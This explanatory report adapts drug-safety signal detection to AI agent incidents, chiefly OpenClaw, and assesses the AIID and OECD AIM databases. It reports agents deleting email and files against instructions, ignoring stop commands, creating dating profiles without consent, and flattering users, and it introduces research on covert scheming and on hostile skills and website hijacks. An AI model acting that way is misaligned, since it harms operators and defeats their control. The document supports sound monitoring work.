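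Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar products. After the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin over muscle damage, reports of muscle damage from other statins increased, according to Cutroneo and colleagues. They also say that recent studies have found stimulated reporting to be less of a problem for signal detection than people once feared. That may not hold for agents, because so many of the known incidents reached the public through the press.

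The simplest check is to calculate the ratio separately for the periods before and after the story. A database that recorded the dates of both the event and the report could allow a second check. If most of the twenty new reports described deletions from before the video, the increase would reflect publicity and not a new fault.

### When one agent hides another's fault

The comparison group can also hide a signal if it includes another agent with the same problem. Suppose a second agent, B, supplied 40 of the group's 60 deletion reports, out of only 200 reports of its own. B's reports make deletion look like a normal complaint about agents. Without B, the comparison group has 20 deletion reports out of 1,700, and agent A's PRR rises from 3.8 to 10.2.

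This effect is called masking. It did little harm in the case of agent A, which passed the thresholds anyway, but it would cause a third agent, C, with 5 deletion reports out of 100, to be missed. With B in the comparison, C's PRR is 1.4, with an interval of 0.6 to 3.4, and C is not flagged. Removing B raises the PRR to 3.1, with an interval of 1.2 to 8.0, which is enough to flag C.

In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) measured masking in EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected side effects. When they removed the product responsible for the most masking, they uncovered 974 further flags, some for real side effects. They judged significant masking to be rare in large databases and found that it mostly affected rarely reported events. An agent database would be more exposed to masking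 than EudraVigilance, because it would be small at first and most of its categories would have few reports.

OpenClaw might account for a large share of the reports on open-source agents. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* dealt with a similar imbalance. Methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the reports on the medicines being compared and had no strong flags. The study repeated the calculation against reports on all medicines given to children, and methylphenidate still had none, so its large share of the reports was unlikely to have masked a signal. The equivalent for OpenClaw would be a comparison with all agents, including commercial ones. But customers of commercial agents can complain to the vendor, so the complaints that reach a public database may not be typical.

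### Duplicates and small counts

One event can enter a database several times. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes how patients, health professionals and manufacturers may each report the same drug reaction. Similarly, an agent's operator might open an issue on GitHub and complain on Reddit about the same incident, and a journalist might then write about it.

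Duplicates distort results most when counts are small. Suppose a little-used agent has 10 of the database's 2,000 reports, and one of the 10 is about deletion. Its ROR is 3.0, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 24, which includes 1, so this is not evidence of a signal. Now suppose the same deletion is reported twice more. The agent has three deletion reports out of 12, its PRR is 7.0, and the lower end of its ROR interval is 2.4. It now passes both the PRR and ROR rules because one event was counted three times. It narrowly fails the IC rule with shrinkage, where its lower limit is about −0.2, which is a good reason to use shrinkage in a young database.

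Software can find many duplicates by matching dates and details, but Cutroneo and colleagues warn that some will probably remain after any cleaning, and recommend reviewing the reports manually. Reports about agents may be harder to match than reports about drugs, because people might report the same incident under a GitHub name, a Reddit name or no name at all. In most cases, a log excerpt with exact times would be enough to tell whether two reports describe the same incident.

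### Why a ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 3.8 means that file deletion makes up 3.8 times as large a share of agent A's reports as of other agents' reports, not that agent A is 3.8 times as likely to delete files. The share can change even if the number of files lost does not. For example, if the developers of agent A fixed half of its other faults, its 88 other reports might fall to 44. The PRR for deletion would then rise to 6.8, even though the agent had become safer.

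An agent that caused ten times as much harm of every kind as its competitors could escape notice, because its mix of complaints would be the same as theirs and every ratio would be 1. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore warn against treating the absence of a flag as proof of safety, and against using these ratios to compare the safety of two drugs.

The EMA guideline points to a correlation between the ratios and the relative risks found in proper follow-up studies. Cutroneo and colleagues describe it as weak to moderate, and limited to certain kinds of side effect. The ratios may help someone decide which flag to investigate first when there is no other evidence, but they can't show that one agent is four times as dangerous as another. To estimate a risk, researchers need to know how many people use each agent and what share of harms those people report.

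An agent can also have a high ratio because of how people use it, even if the software has no fault. If people mostly use agent A to tidy their mailboxes, and the other agents mostly write code, agent A has far more opportunities to delete an email. In medicine, this is called confounding by indication. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug can appear to cause it. One remedy is to compare the drug only with others for the same disease. Similarly, agent A could be compared only with other mailbox assistants. Cutroneo and colleagues would still begin with the full database, because a narrow comparison can hide a fault that all the mailbox assistants share.

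### What counts as the "drug"

A working copy of an agent has a harness, a model and perhaps a dozen skills, most of them with version numbers. Any of these components or versions could go in the first row of the table, where a medicine's named active ingredient would go.

Reports are easiest to group by harness, since operators usually know which program they installed. This grouping would suit a fault like the one behind Summer Yue's lost instruction. A fault in a model would be clearer in a table of models, because it would appear with that model across different harnesses. Grouping by skill is harder, because ClawHub lists so many skills that few reports would concern any one of them. Versions matter because a bug may exist for only two weeks, and reports from earlier and later releases would dilute its signal.

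Grouping reports by the exact combination of agent, model and version would be the most informative, but it requires far more reports. If agent A's 12 deletion reports were spread over four models and three versions, there would be twelve combinations with an average of one report each. It's possible that none would reach the minimum of three, in which case the deletions would no longer be flagged.

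Testing the harness and the model separately can also mislead analysts. If nearly everyone runs agent A with the same model, reports about that model will also contain many deletions, even if the harness causes all of them. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with drugs that doctors often prescribe together. Analysts would have to see what happens when agent A runs on another model, and when the original model runs in another harness.

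Another method can help detect faults that arise only from a combination. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes a measure called omega, which estimates how often a harm should appear in reports that name two drugs if each contributes only its own risk. Suppose deletion is the harm in 2% of reports that name neither a certain harness nor a certain model, 4% of those that name only the harness, and 3% of those that name only the model. Adding the extra odds from each gives an expected share of about 5% for reports that name both. If the actual share is 12%, the pair deserves investigation. In cancer medicine, *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* treats two drugs given together as a single exposure in this way.

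Analysts also have to decide how broad to make the categories in the table's columns. Narrow categories such as "deleted an email" and "deleted a calendar entry" leave too few reports in each, while "malfunction" is too broad to be useful. For medicines, the EMA guideline recommends fairly detailed terms, but lets analysts merge two terms if an ordinary reporter could not be expected to choose between them. By that standard, "deleted my files" and "lost my data" belong together, while "ignored a command to stop" needs its own category. Yue's report would count in both categories.

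A sensible system would record every component, scan routinely by harness and by model, and examine versions and combinations when a flag needs explaining. The published accounts of the three OpenClaw incidents have too little detail even for this, since all of them omit the version and most omit the model.

### Collecting reports in order to add them up

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting system for AI that has this kind of analysis built in. The proposal has three requirements. Members of the public report their own experiences with one specific AI system. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how that AI system behaves. The administrator also decides in advance what pattern would lead to action, such as withdrawing a version or starting an investigation.

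To their knowledge, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. They consider existing incident databases unsuitable because these collect news events about all sorts of AI systems and allow little more than rough counts by type and severity. Their nearest working example is a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing medical notes. Researchers clustered the comments and found types of error that might affect patients' safety, but they did so afterwards, without a running statistical test.

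Analysing reports together matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, is meant for finding patterns across reports and has revealed many side effects.

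Complaints on social media sometimes reveal a fault without anyone having to collect them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it flattering them and endorsing delusions. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, since the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots. A fault that makes an agent lose one instruction in a very full mailbox would affect fewer users and wouldn't make for funny screenshots.

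Their proposal also assumes that the administrator can get a problem dealt with. A company can withdraw its own model, and an outside body can pressure the company through the press or the courts. But an outside body that found a dangerous fork of OpenClaw might have nobody to pressure.

### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical test for whether a system harms some groups of people more than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If men under 30 make up a tenth of the people who received a vaccine but send four-tenths of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of four. The administrator chooses a factor, β, and the test flags any group over-represented by more than that.

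An administrator will want to check for a signal after every new report. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and after enough checks one becomes almost certain. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which remain valid no matter how often the administrator checks.

The version they prefer works like a bet. If a group has 10% of the users and β is 2, the group should supply no more than 20% of the reports. The administrator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from the group. At the highest stake the test allows, a win multiplies the money by 1.8 and a loss by 0.8. If the group supplies exactly 20% of the reports, the bet is fair because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If it supplies 40%, the money grows by about 11% per report.

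The test flags the group when the money passes a limit, which is the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 10% chance, the limit is $200, and the group that supplies 40% of the reports would typically reach it after about 50 reports. The real test takes somewhat longer because its stake starts at zero and is adjusted as reports come in. The chance of ever wrongly flagging any group stays below 10%.

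That guarantee covers over-representation among the reports. To conclude anything about harm, the administrator must assume something about who reports. Suppose no group sends more than 1.25 times as many reports per harmed person as the average. A group with 1.75 times its expected share of the reports must then suffer harm at at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate. The administrator can't tell from the reports alone whether 1.25 is right.

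A second formula estimates the minimum share of the group that has suffered harm, but it depends even more heavily on assumptions. The minimum is (β − F) / (T − F), where T is how often harmed members report and F is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. With β = 1.5 and F = 1, at least half the group has suffered harm if T is 2, but the minimum drops to a quarter if T is 3.

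The method also requires the administrator to know each group's share of the users. Its basic form assumes that reports are independent of one another and that their mix is stable. A viral story would violate this assumption, but the paper discusses ways to relax it.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They entered the reports in order of arrival and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, around the time the youngest of them became eligible for vaccination. Raising β to 3 delayed the first flag only until 5 April. Researchers later confirmed the risk to young men using more data.

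The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, which doctors had first noticed in individual patients. They also estimated the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the share of young people by the share of men, because the official figures did not count young men separately. The test compared reports with vaccinations and did not account for each group's usual rate of myocarditis, so a group that gets the disease more often anyway could also stand out.

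The mortgage experiment was harder. Dai and colleagues used 2019 records from three large American lenders, covering about 183,000 rejected applicants in 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so they simulated three reporting patterns: applicants in good financial health report most, all rejected applicants report, or those in poor financial health report most. In the third case, many reports come from people the lender may have had good reason to reject.

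The table gives the average number of reports the betting test needed before its first flag. The figure in brackets is how often the flagged group really suffered the harm, as a multiple of the average rate.

| β | Healthy applicants report most | All report | Unhealthy applicants report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
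| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

On average, the test found groups that were worse off, even when most reports came from the wrong people. But the number of reports it needed grew very quickly with β. A faster, approximate version was less reliable. With β = 1.6 and mostly unhealthy applicants reporting, it stopped after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged suffered the harm only 1.05 times as often as average.

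For agents, the groups could be operators of different versions or models of OpenClaw. The test would need only each group's share of operators, which a random sample could estimate even if nobody knew the total. If 10% of operators ran a certain version and 40% of deletion reports named it, the version would be over-represented by a factor of four. Reporting habits could account for much of that, because the first people to install a new version are often enthusiasts who know where to report a bug. If they report three times as readily as the average operator, the guaranteed increase in harm falls from a factor of four to about 1.3.

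A more immediate obstacle is the small number of reports. Detecting a strong effect in the vaccine data took 61 reports of one specific harm, and detection in the mortgage data took at least hundreds. Three OpenClaw incidents, each involving a different harm, are far too few for either this test or a two-by-two table. Even thousands of reports from outsiders would be of limited use, because people like the bookkeeper's client can't name the version that harmed them.

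## Two AI incident databases put to the test

Statistical methods need many incidents to work with, and two public databases have them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) adds new ones every day. Both databases depend on what people publish, so their counts may rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the number of harms. Researchers can check this only where someone has counted the same harms more thoroughly, as California does for self-driving cars.

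### How people build the AIID

Anyone can submit a published account of an incident, usually a news article, to the AIID. An editor adds it to an existing incident or opens a new one with its own number, date and short description. The 1,200 incidents had 5,300 of these reports in total. Each incident also has a list of who allegedly developed the AI system, who deployed it, who suffered harm and which systems played a part.

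If the same system later causes the same harm in the same way, the new case becomes a "variant" under the first. Unlike an ordinary incident, a variant does not need to have appeared anywhere outside the database. Another operator whose agent forgot an instruction and deleted her email could therefore add her case to Summer Yue's even if it had never been published. None of the OpenClaw entries has a variant so far. The bookkeeper's client could add a variant only if someone had already published a similar case.

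Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AIID hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. One sorts incidents by the harm they caused, another by the system's purpose, technology and technical fault. No scheme covers the whole database. Of the five incidents linked to OpenClaw, only the one about malicious skills has labels from any scheme, and a machine assigned them.

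### How software builds AIM

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process with no step at which a person checks an entry:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
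3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event that started as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the type of harm and the country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

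The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It gives two figures for the output, about ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 a day in another.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a story that develops over several weeks can produce several entries. AIM also accepts articles only from established news outlets, so it excludes complaints on GitHub or a post on a company website like Andrew Bird's.

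### Self-driving cars in California

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They must also report the miles driven, and they face penalties if they don't comply. The number of collision reports therefore doesn't depend on news coverage.

Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving car incidents in the AIID. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, introduced the AIID in 2021, so hostility to the database is unlikely to explain the paper's unflattering results.

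The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. That difference matters because the two monthly counts hardly rose and fell together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 means that they move in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one series that the other accounts for, which is only about 1.5%.

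Abraham and colleagues also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction, in case the press had been late. The correlation was highest with the AIID two months behind, but it was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

### What agreement in 15.3% of months means

The paper's second test borrows from public health. Epidemiologists often don't know exactly how many people have a disease, but they can tell whether it is spreading or endemic, meaning it has settled at a steady level. Abraham and colleagues define six such phases for AI incidents: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated.

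Fixed rules assigned a phase to each month, separately for the AIID and the state's reports. A month without incidents went into the first phase. For other months, the phase depended on how far the count was from the average and whether counts had been rising over three months.

The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, but its percentages fit 85.) Some matches would occur even if the series were unrelated, and the paper puts this chance agreement at 9.7%, or about eight months. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the agreement was, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

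κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here was 0.062, so a regulator could infer almost nothing about a month's phase in the official record from its phase in the AIID.

However, the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match in those 46 months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, or a third. That is still poor agreement, but the low kappa partly reflects how few incidents the AIID has.

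The rules are also fragile with such small numbers. When Abraham and colleagues raised one cut-off to half a standard deviation above the average, 26 of the 128 months in the full AIID series switched from "unmitigated" to "mitigated", though nobody had checked whether any company had mitigated anything. Those 26 months were probably the ones with exactly one incident.

The two sources don't cover quite the same events either. The AIID series includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising. It also includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. A comparison limited to Californian collisions might have matched more closely, but it would have had even fewer incidents.

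The failure is clearer in the case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its officially recorded collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none. The AIID's incidents rose slightly over the same period, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but anyone relying on the AIID would have missed the fall in Cruise's collisions.

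### What the mileage adds

California's mileage reports measure exposure, so they can turn a count of collisions into a rate.

Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The AIID gained 39 incidents in that time, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed almost flat, while the rate per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents.

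The evidence for a falling rate is weak. If the true rate had stayed constant, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The calculation also divides the number of incidents in the AIID by the mileage, even though compulsory collision reports were available, so the rate could have fallen merely because reporters lost interest in minor crashes.

The mileage at least makes it possible to check whether the incident rate has changed. No such rate can be calculated for OpenClaw, because nobody knows whether its five incidents in six months came from a hundred thousand agents or several million.

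### What an informed reader can still find

Abraham and colleagues still see a use for the AIID. They argue that a panel of people who know an industry well could read the incidents and judge what phase that industry is in, much as public health officials declare an epidemic on incomplete data.

They demonstrate this with the same cars, leaving out Teslas and concentrating on California. They assume that no company seeking a profit would make its cars more dangerous, so the number of collisions depends mainly on how far the cars drive. On that assumption, the most useful event to look for in the AIID is a company starting or stopping operations.

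The paper picks out three events: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, a collision in June 2022 that showed Cruise had joined Waymo there, and the October 2023 accident that took Cruise off the roads. According to the paper, these events mark two of the most important changes in the statistical record, the ones around the period of greatest risk.

This is a plausible way to read the database, but it is a demonstration rather than a test, because the people who chose the three events also wrote the paper and had access to the official figures. A better test would be to give the AIID's entries to several experts who had not seen the collision reports and compare their conclusions. The paper also acknowledges that its reading detects changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

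The central assumption would not hold for OpenClaw. Waymo has a strong interest in preventing collisions, but someone who writes a malicious skill wants to do harm, and a fork's owner may never fix a known fault. Even a well-meant update can make an agent worse. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption* describes deleted data and widespread outages after software updates. Experts on OpenClaw would have to judge both how much people use it and how dangerous it has become, without anything like the mileage reports.

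### Deepfakes made with free software

Deepfakes resemble OpenClaw much more than self-driving cars do. Many of the tools for making fake images, video and voices are open-source projects on GitHub, with anonymous users and no company that could withdraw every copy. Deepfakes also have no official count to compare with the AIID.

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated how widely available the tools were by adding up the GitHub stars of eight popular projects, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". They then used a statistical model to predict each month's incidents from these two measures and the passage of time. The paper defines excess risk as the difference between the actual and predicted numbers on a logarithmic scale.

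The main analysis found a lasting rise in excess risk from March 2022. Before then the AIID had 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, and from then on it averaged 6.5. Average excess risk over the following 43 months was above the paper's threshold. The raw count did not surge until 2023, so Abraham and colleagues believe the adjustment revealed the change a year earlier.

There are good reasons to doubt the March 2022 date. The paper links the rise to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its appendix attributes a "viral explosion" in 2023 to Roop. When Abraham and colleagues changed how quickly stars lose weight, the main rise began in February 2022. Another run put it in September 2021, and a finer division of the data put the shift to a high level in January 2023. All the versions show more risk later than earlier, but they don't establish that anything in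 particular happened in March 2022.

The finer division also shows how much the estimate of excess risk depends on star counts. Between February and September 2025 the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period. Yet excess risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars, and the phase rules labelled the period "rare mitigated". Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or star counts had merely grown faster than incidents.

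The paper's point about recalls doesn't depend on any of these dates. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its autonomous driving, and investigators knew which company to question. By contrast, people had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times before anyone was responsible for governing them, and nobody could recall those copies.

The paper recommends acting through services that users depend on, such as hosting platforms and model providers. As evidence, it cites a TikTok policy from August 2020. Excess risk fell sharply after that policy, while later laws and international declarations had no clear effect. The TikTok result is statistically significant but hard to trust, because the comparison covers three months on each side of the policy, and at 0.3 incidents a month, three months would contain about one incident. The recommendation fits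 what ClawHub can do about malicious skills, but the TikTok result adds little support for it.

### Measuring the use of free software

GitHub stars are a poor measure of how much a program is used. A star doesn't show that anyone ran the program, and it usually remains after the person who gave it stops using the program. The blog Roborhythms reports that OpenClaw passed 200,000 stars faster than any project before it, which shows how quickly news of it spread. Publicity also brings incidents to the databases, so both numbers in a rate of incidents per star can reflect publicity.

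Giving older stars less weight helps, but nobody knows how quickly the weight should fall. After two years, 1,000 stars count as 500 with a half-life of 24 months, but as about 63 with a half-life of six months. Abraham and colleagues also rescaled their index to run from 10 to 100, so it could show at most a tenfold difference even if the use of deepfake tools had grown a hundredfold.

Several other measures are possible for OpenClaw:

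| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | People who bookmarked the project | Follows publicity and rarely falls |
| Downloads or new installations | Copies made | Includes tests, repeats and copies that someone soon deleted |
| Exposed installations | Copies that outsiders can reach | Misses protected copies and falls when security improves |
| Share of model calls | Requests to hosted models | Misses agents whose model runs at home |
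| Opt-in counts | Running copies whose operators agreed to take part | Volunteers may differ from other operators |

The choice of denominator can determine whether the incident rate appears to rise or fall. OpenClaw's stars rose by about a tenth between two published counts, while its exposed installations fell by about a seventh between March and October 2026. If both changes had covered the same period and the number of incidents had stayed constant, incidents per star would have fallen by about 9% and incidents per exposed installation would have risen by about 17%.

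Downloads are a closer measure of actual use than stars. But the foundation's figure of 4.5 million new installations a week can't be a weekly gain in users, because at that rate OpenClaw would have gained more than 200 million users in a year. The count of exposed installations includes only those that are running, but it would drop to zero if every operator protected the control page, even if the agents were still deleting email.

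Model calls come closest to miles driven because they measure how much an agent does. An agent that sorts a thousand emails a day has many more chances to make a mistake than one that checks the weather. A provider could count the requests that contain OpenClaw's standard instructions, though it might miss forks that have changed them. It would have to publish the total number of calls as well as OpenClaw's share. If the share fell from 5% to 4% while total calls doubled, OpenClaw's use would have grown by 60%.

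Opt-in counts are the only one of these measures that could easily include the version and installed skills, so they would suit the tests that compare a version's share of reports with its share of operators. To estimate the total number of copies, researchers would also have to survey operators to find out what share opt in. If 20,000 copies took part and the survey found that 5% of operators had opted in, the estimate would be about 400,000 copies, but if the true share was 4%, the total would be about 500,000. People who chose OpenClaw because they alone control it may be especially reluctant to take part.

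### What the AIID records about OpenClaw

In late November 2026, the AI Incident Database's page on OpenClaw linked it to five incidents: the attack by MJ Rathbun, the ones involving Yue's inbox and the gym waiting list, the malicious skills (*Incident 1368*), and the break-in at Taiwanese government systems (*Incident 1646*).

| Incident and date | Reports | Model | OpenClaw version | Particular skill | Deployer | Time until entry |
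|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills, 1 February | 4 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Unknown attackers | At most 11 days |
| MJ Rathbun, 11 February | 6 | Unknown | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yue's inbox, 23 February | 1 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Summer Yue | 115 days |
| Gym waiting list, 30 April | 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Andrew Bird | At most 108 days |
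| Taiwan, 1 July | 4 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Suspected China-linked hackers | Unknown |

Only one entry names a model, and none gives the version of OpenClaw. The missing skill names matter most in the first entry, which groups hundreds of hostile skills from several campaigns as one incident. Grouping them is reasonable because it avoids counting near-identical copies separately, but an operator could not use the entry to check whether a skill on her machine was among them.

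Some entries appeared much faster than others. An archived copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1368* shows that the malicious skills were in the database by 12 February, 11 days after the date it gives for the incident. Yue's case took almost four months to appear. A copy of the Spanish version of the gym incident's entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1642*, shows that it was there by 16 August, six days after the ABC story but more than three months after the event.

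The number of reports does not show how serious an incident was. The MJ Rathbun incident has the most, with six, but four of those are Shambaugh's own blog posts. One of the posts is titled "The Operator Came Forward", but the main description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* includes no details from the operator's statement, such as the use of several models. Readers have to open the linked reports to find those details.

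### How AIM divides the same news

AIM can have several entries for the same events, which is the opposite problem from the AIID's single entry for hundreds of skills. In a sample of fifteen AIM entries from 2026 about OpenClaw or the gym incident, at least eleven overlap with another entry.

Some of the OECD's entries overlap. Two cover ClawJacked, a flaw that let a malicious website take over an agent running on the visitor's machine: *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), dated 28 February, and *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), dated a day later. The first also describes an agent deleting email. This is probably Yue's case, which already had its own entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

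Three OECD entries cover malicious skills. *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) is devoted to them. They also appear in *Global Security Risks and Attacks Linked to OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), as "malicious plugins", and in *Security Incidents and Warnings Over OpenClaw AI Agent Vulnerabilities*. The second entry also covers bans on OpenClaw, as does the earlier *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). OECD entries from 30 January and 8 February both cover exposed installations.

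Two entries on China also largely overlap. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* (2026) combines data breaches, deepfake scams and credit card theft. In the OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China*, the summary and the explanation of the label, both written by language models, contradict each other. The summary mentions leaks, fraud and stolen information, but the explanation says that nobody has reported a specific harm and therefore classifies the entry as a hazard.

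The fifteen entries cover about ten separate matters when grouped by subject, and these duplicates would distort any comparison of complaints between agents. A search for OpenClaw could also miss the gym incident, because the OECD entry's title and summary mention only Claude.

AIM's titles and summaries contain even less technical detail than the AIID's entries. The gym entry names Claude but not which Claude model, and Yue is the only operator named in the sample. None identifies the OpenClaw version or a particular skill. AIM's summary reports that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, while the AIID describes an attempt to delete them.

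An agent can be involved in an incident without causing the harm. In the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), ordinary malware stole OpenClaw's configuration files, keys and memory. This harmed the operator, but the agent contributed only by storing valuable information on the machine.

### Who the databases call the developer

The AIID lists OpenClaw as a developer in two of the five incidents and Peter Steinberger in the other three. According to the entry on malicious skills, "Malicious actors and OpenClaw developed an AI system" that unknown attackers then deployed. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote the harness and ran the registry, but the attackers wrote the skills. The MJ Rathbun entry also lists Moltbook, a social network for agents, as a developer.

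All three incidents that name Steinberger happened after Mijares Torres reported on 15 February that OpenAI had hired him. He created OpenClaw and may have kept contributing to it, so the word "developer" is defensible, and the AI Incident Database marks these roles as alleged. But its page *Peter Steinberger* lists the Taiwanese break-in under "Incidents involved as Developer", which a reader could easily take as an accusation, even though the hackers chose the target and built their own system on top of OpenClaw and another program.

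The label also causes trouble for analysts who count incidents by developer. They will find two for OpenClaw and three for Steinberger, although all five involve the same harness. The gym entry in the AI Incident Database names both Anthropic, which supplied the model, and Steinberger, who started the harness, without distinguishing their roles. Separate fields for the harness maintainer, model provider and skill author would fix this without implying that any of them caused the harm.

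AIM has a similar problem. Its summary of the security warnings describes OpenClaw as a platform "developed by Peter Steinberger" that caused data loss and password theft, but the explanation below it attributes the stolen information to malicious skill packages.

### What the databases are good for

Both databases can show that a kind of harm exists, but not how often agents cause it. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes agents that set up dating profiles without their users' knowledge, in at least one case with a real person's photos. The AIID's OpenClaw page doesn't list this incident. One such case is enough reason for a dating site to check whether agents are creating accounts.

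AIM is better for noticing new stories quickly, since its process runs daily. The AIID is better for studying an incident, because it collects the reports in one place and its editors can separate events that a language model might combine. Investigators can use those reports to find witnesses and ask them for the agent's version and logs, which the entries lack.

Both databases also record what the press pays attention to. The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses AIM to study that attention. It sorts the coverage into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and examines how each theme's share changes. A growing share of coverage may or may not mean that a theme is doing more harm.

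Readers easily lose that distinction. Early in 2026 the AIID published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that four days later *The Guardian* ran an article on the post under a headline that called it a study and said it had found such fraud "on an industrial scale".

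## Reading social media for agent failures

Press-based databases miss harms that no journalist covers, but some people who see an agent misbehave post screenshots. The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for such posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory doesn't need logs, customer lists or other help from a vendor, so it can find failures of OpenClaw as easily as those of a commercial product.

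*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first five months of results. It defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what an AI system's users or developers want. A single post can rarely prove all of this, so the Observatory also counts "scheming-related" incidents, in which an AI system acts against its user's wishes or conceals something. For example, an agent that openly deletes a folder its user told it to keep would count.

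### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The process has four stages:

1. **Collection.** Software gathers posts that mention AI and contain either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. They must also include a word that suggests misbehaviour, such as "delete" or "without asking", or alarm, such as "terrifying" or "wtf". This produced 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.
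2. **Screening.** A cheap language model discards posts that clearly have nothing to do with the subject. Its instructions tell it to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
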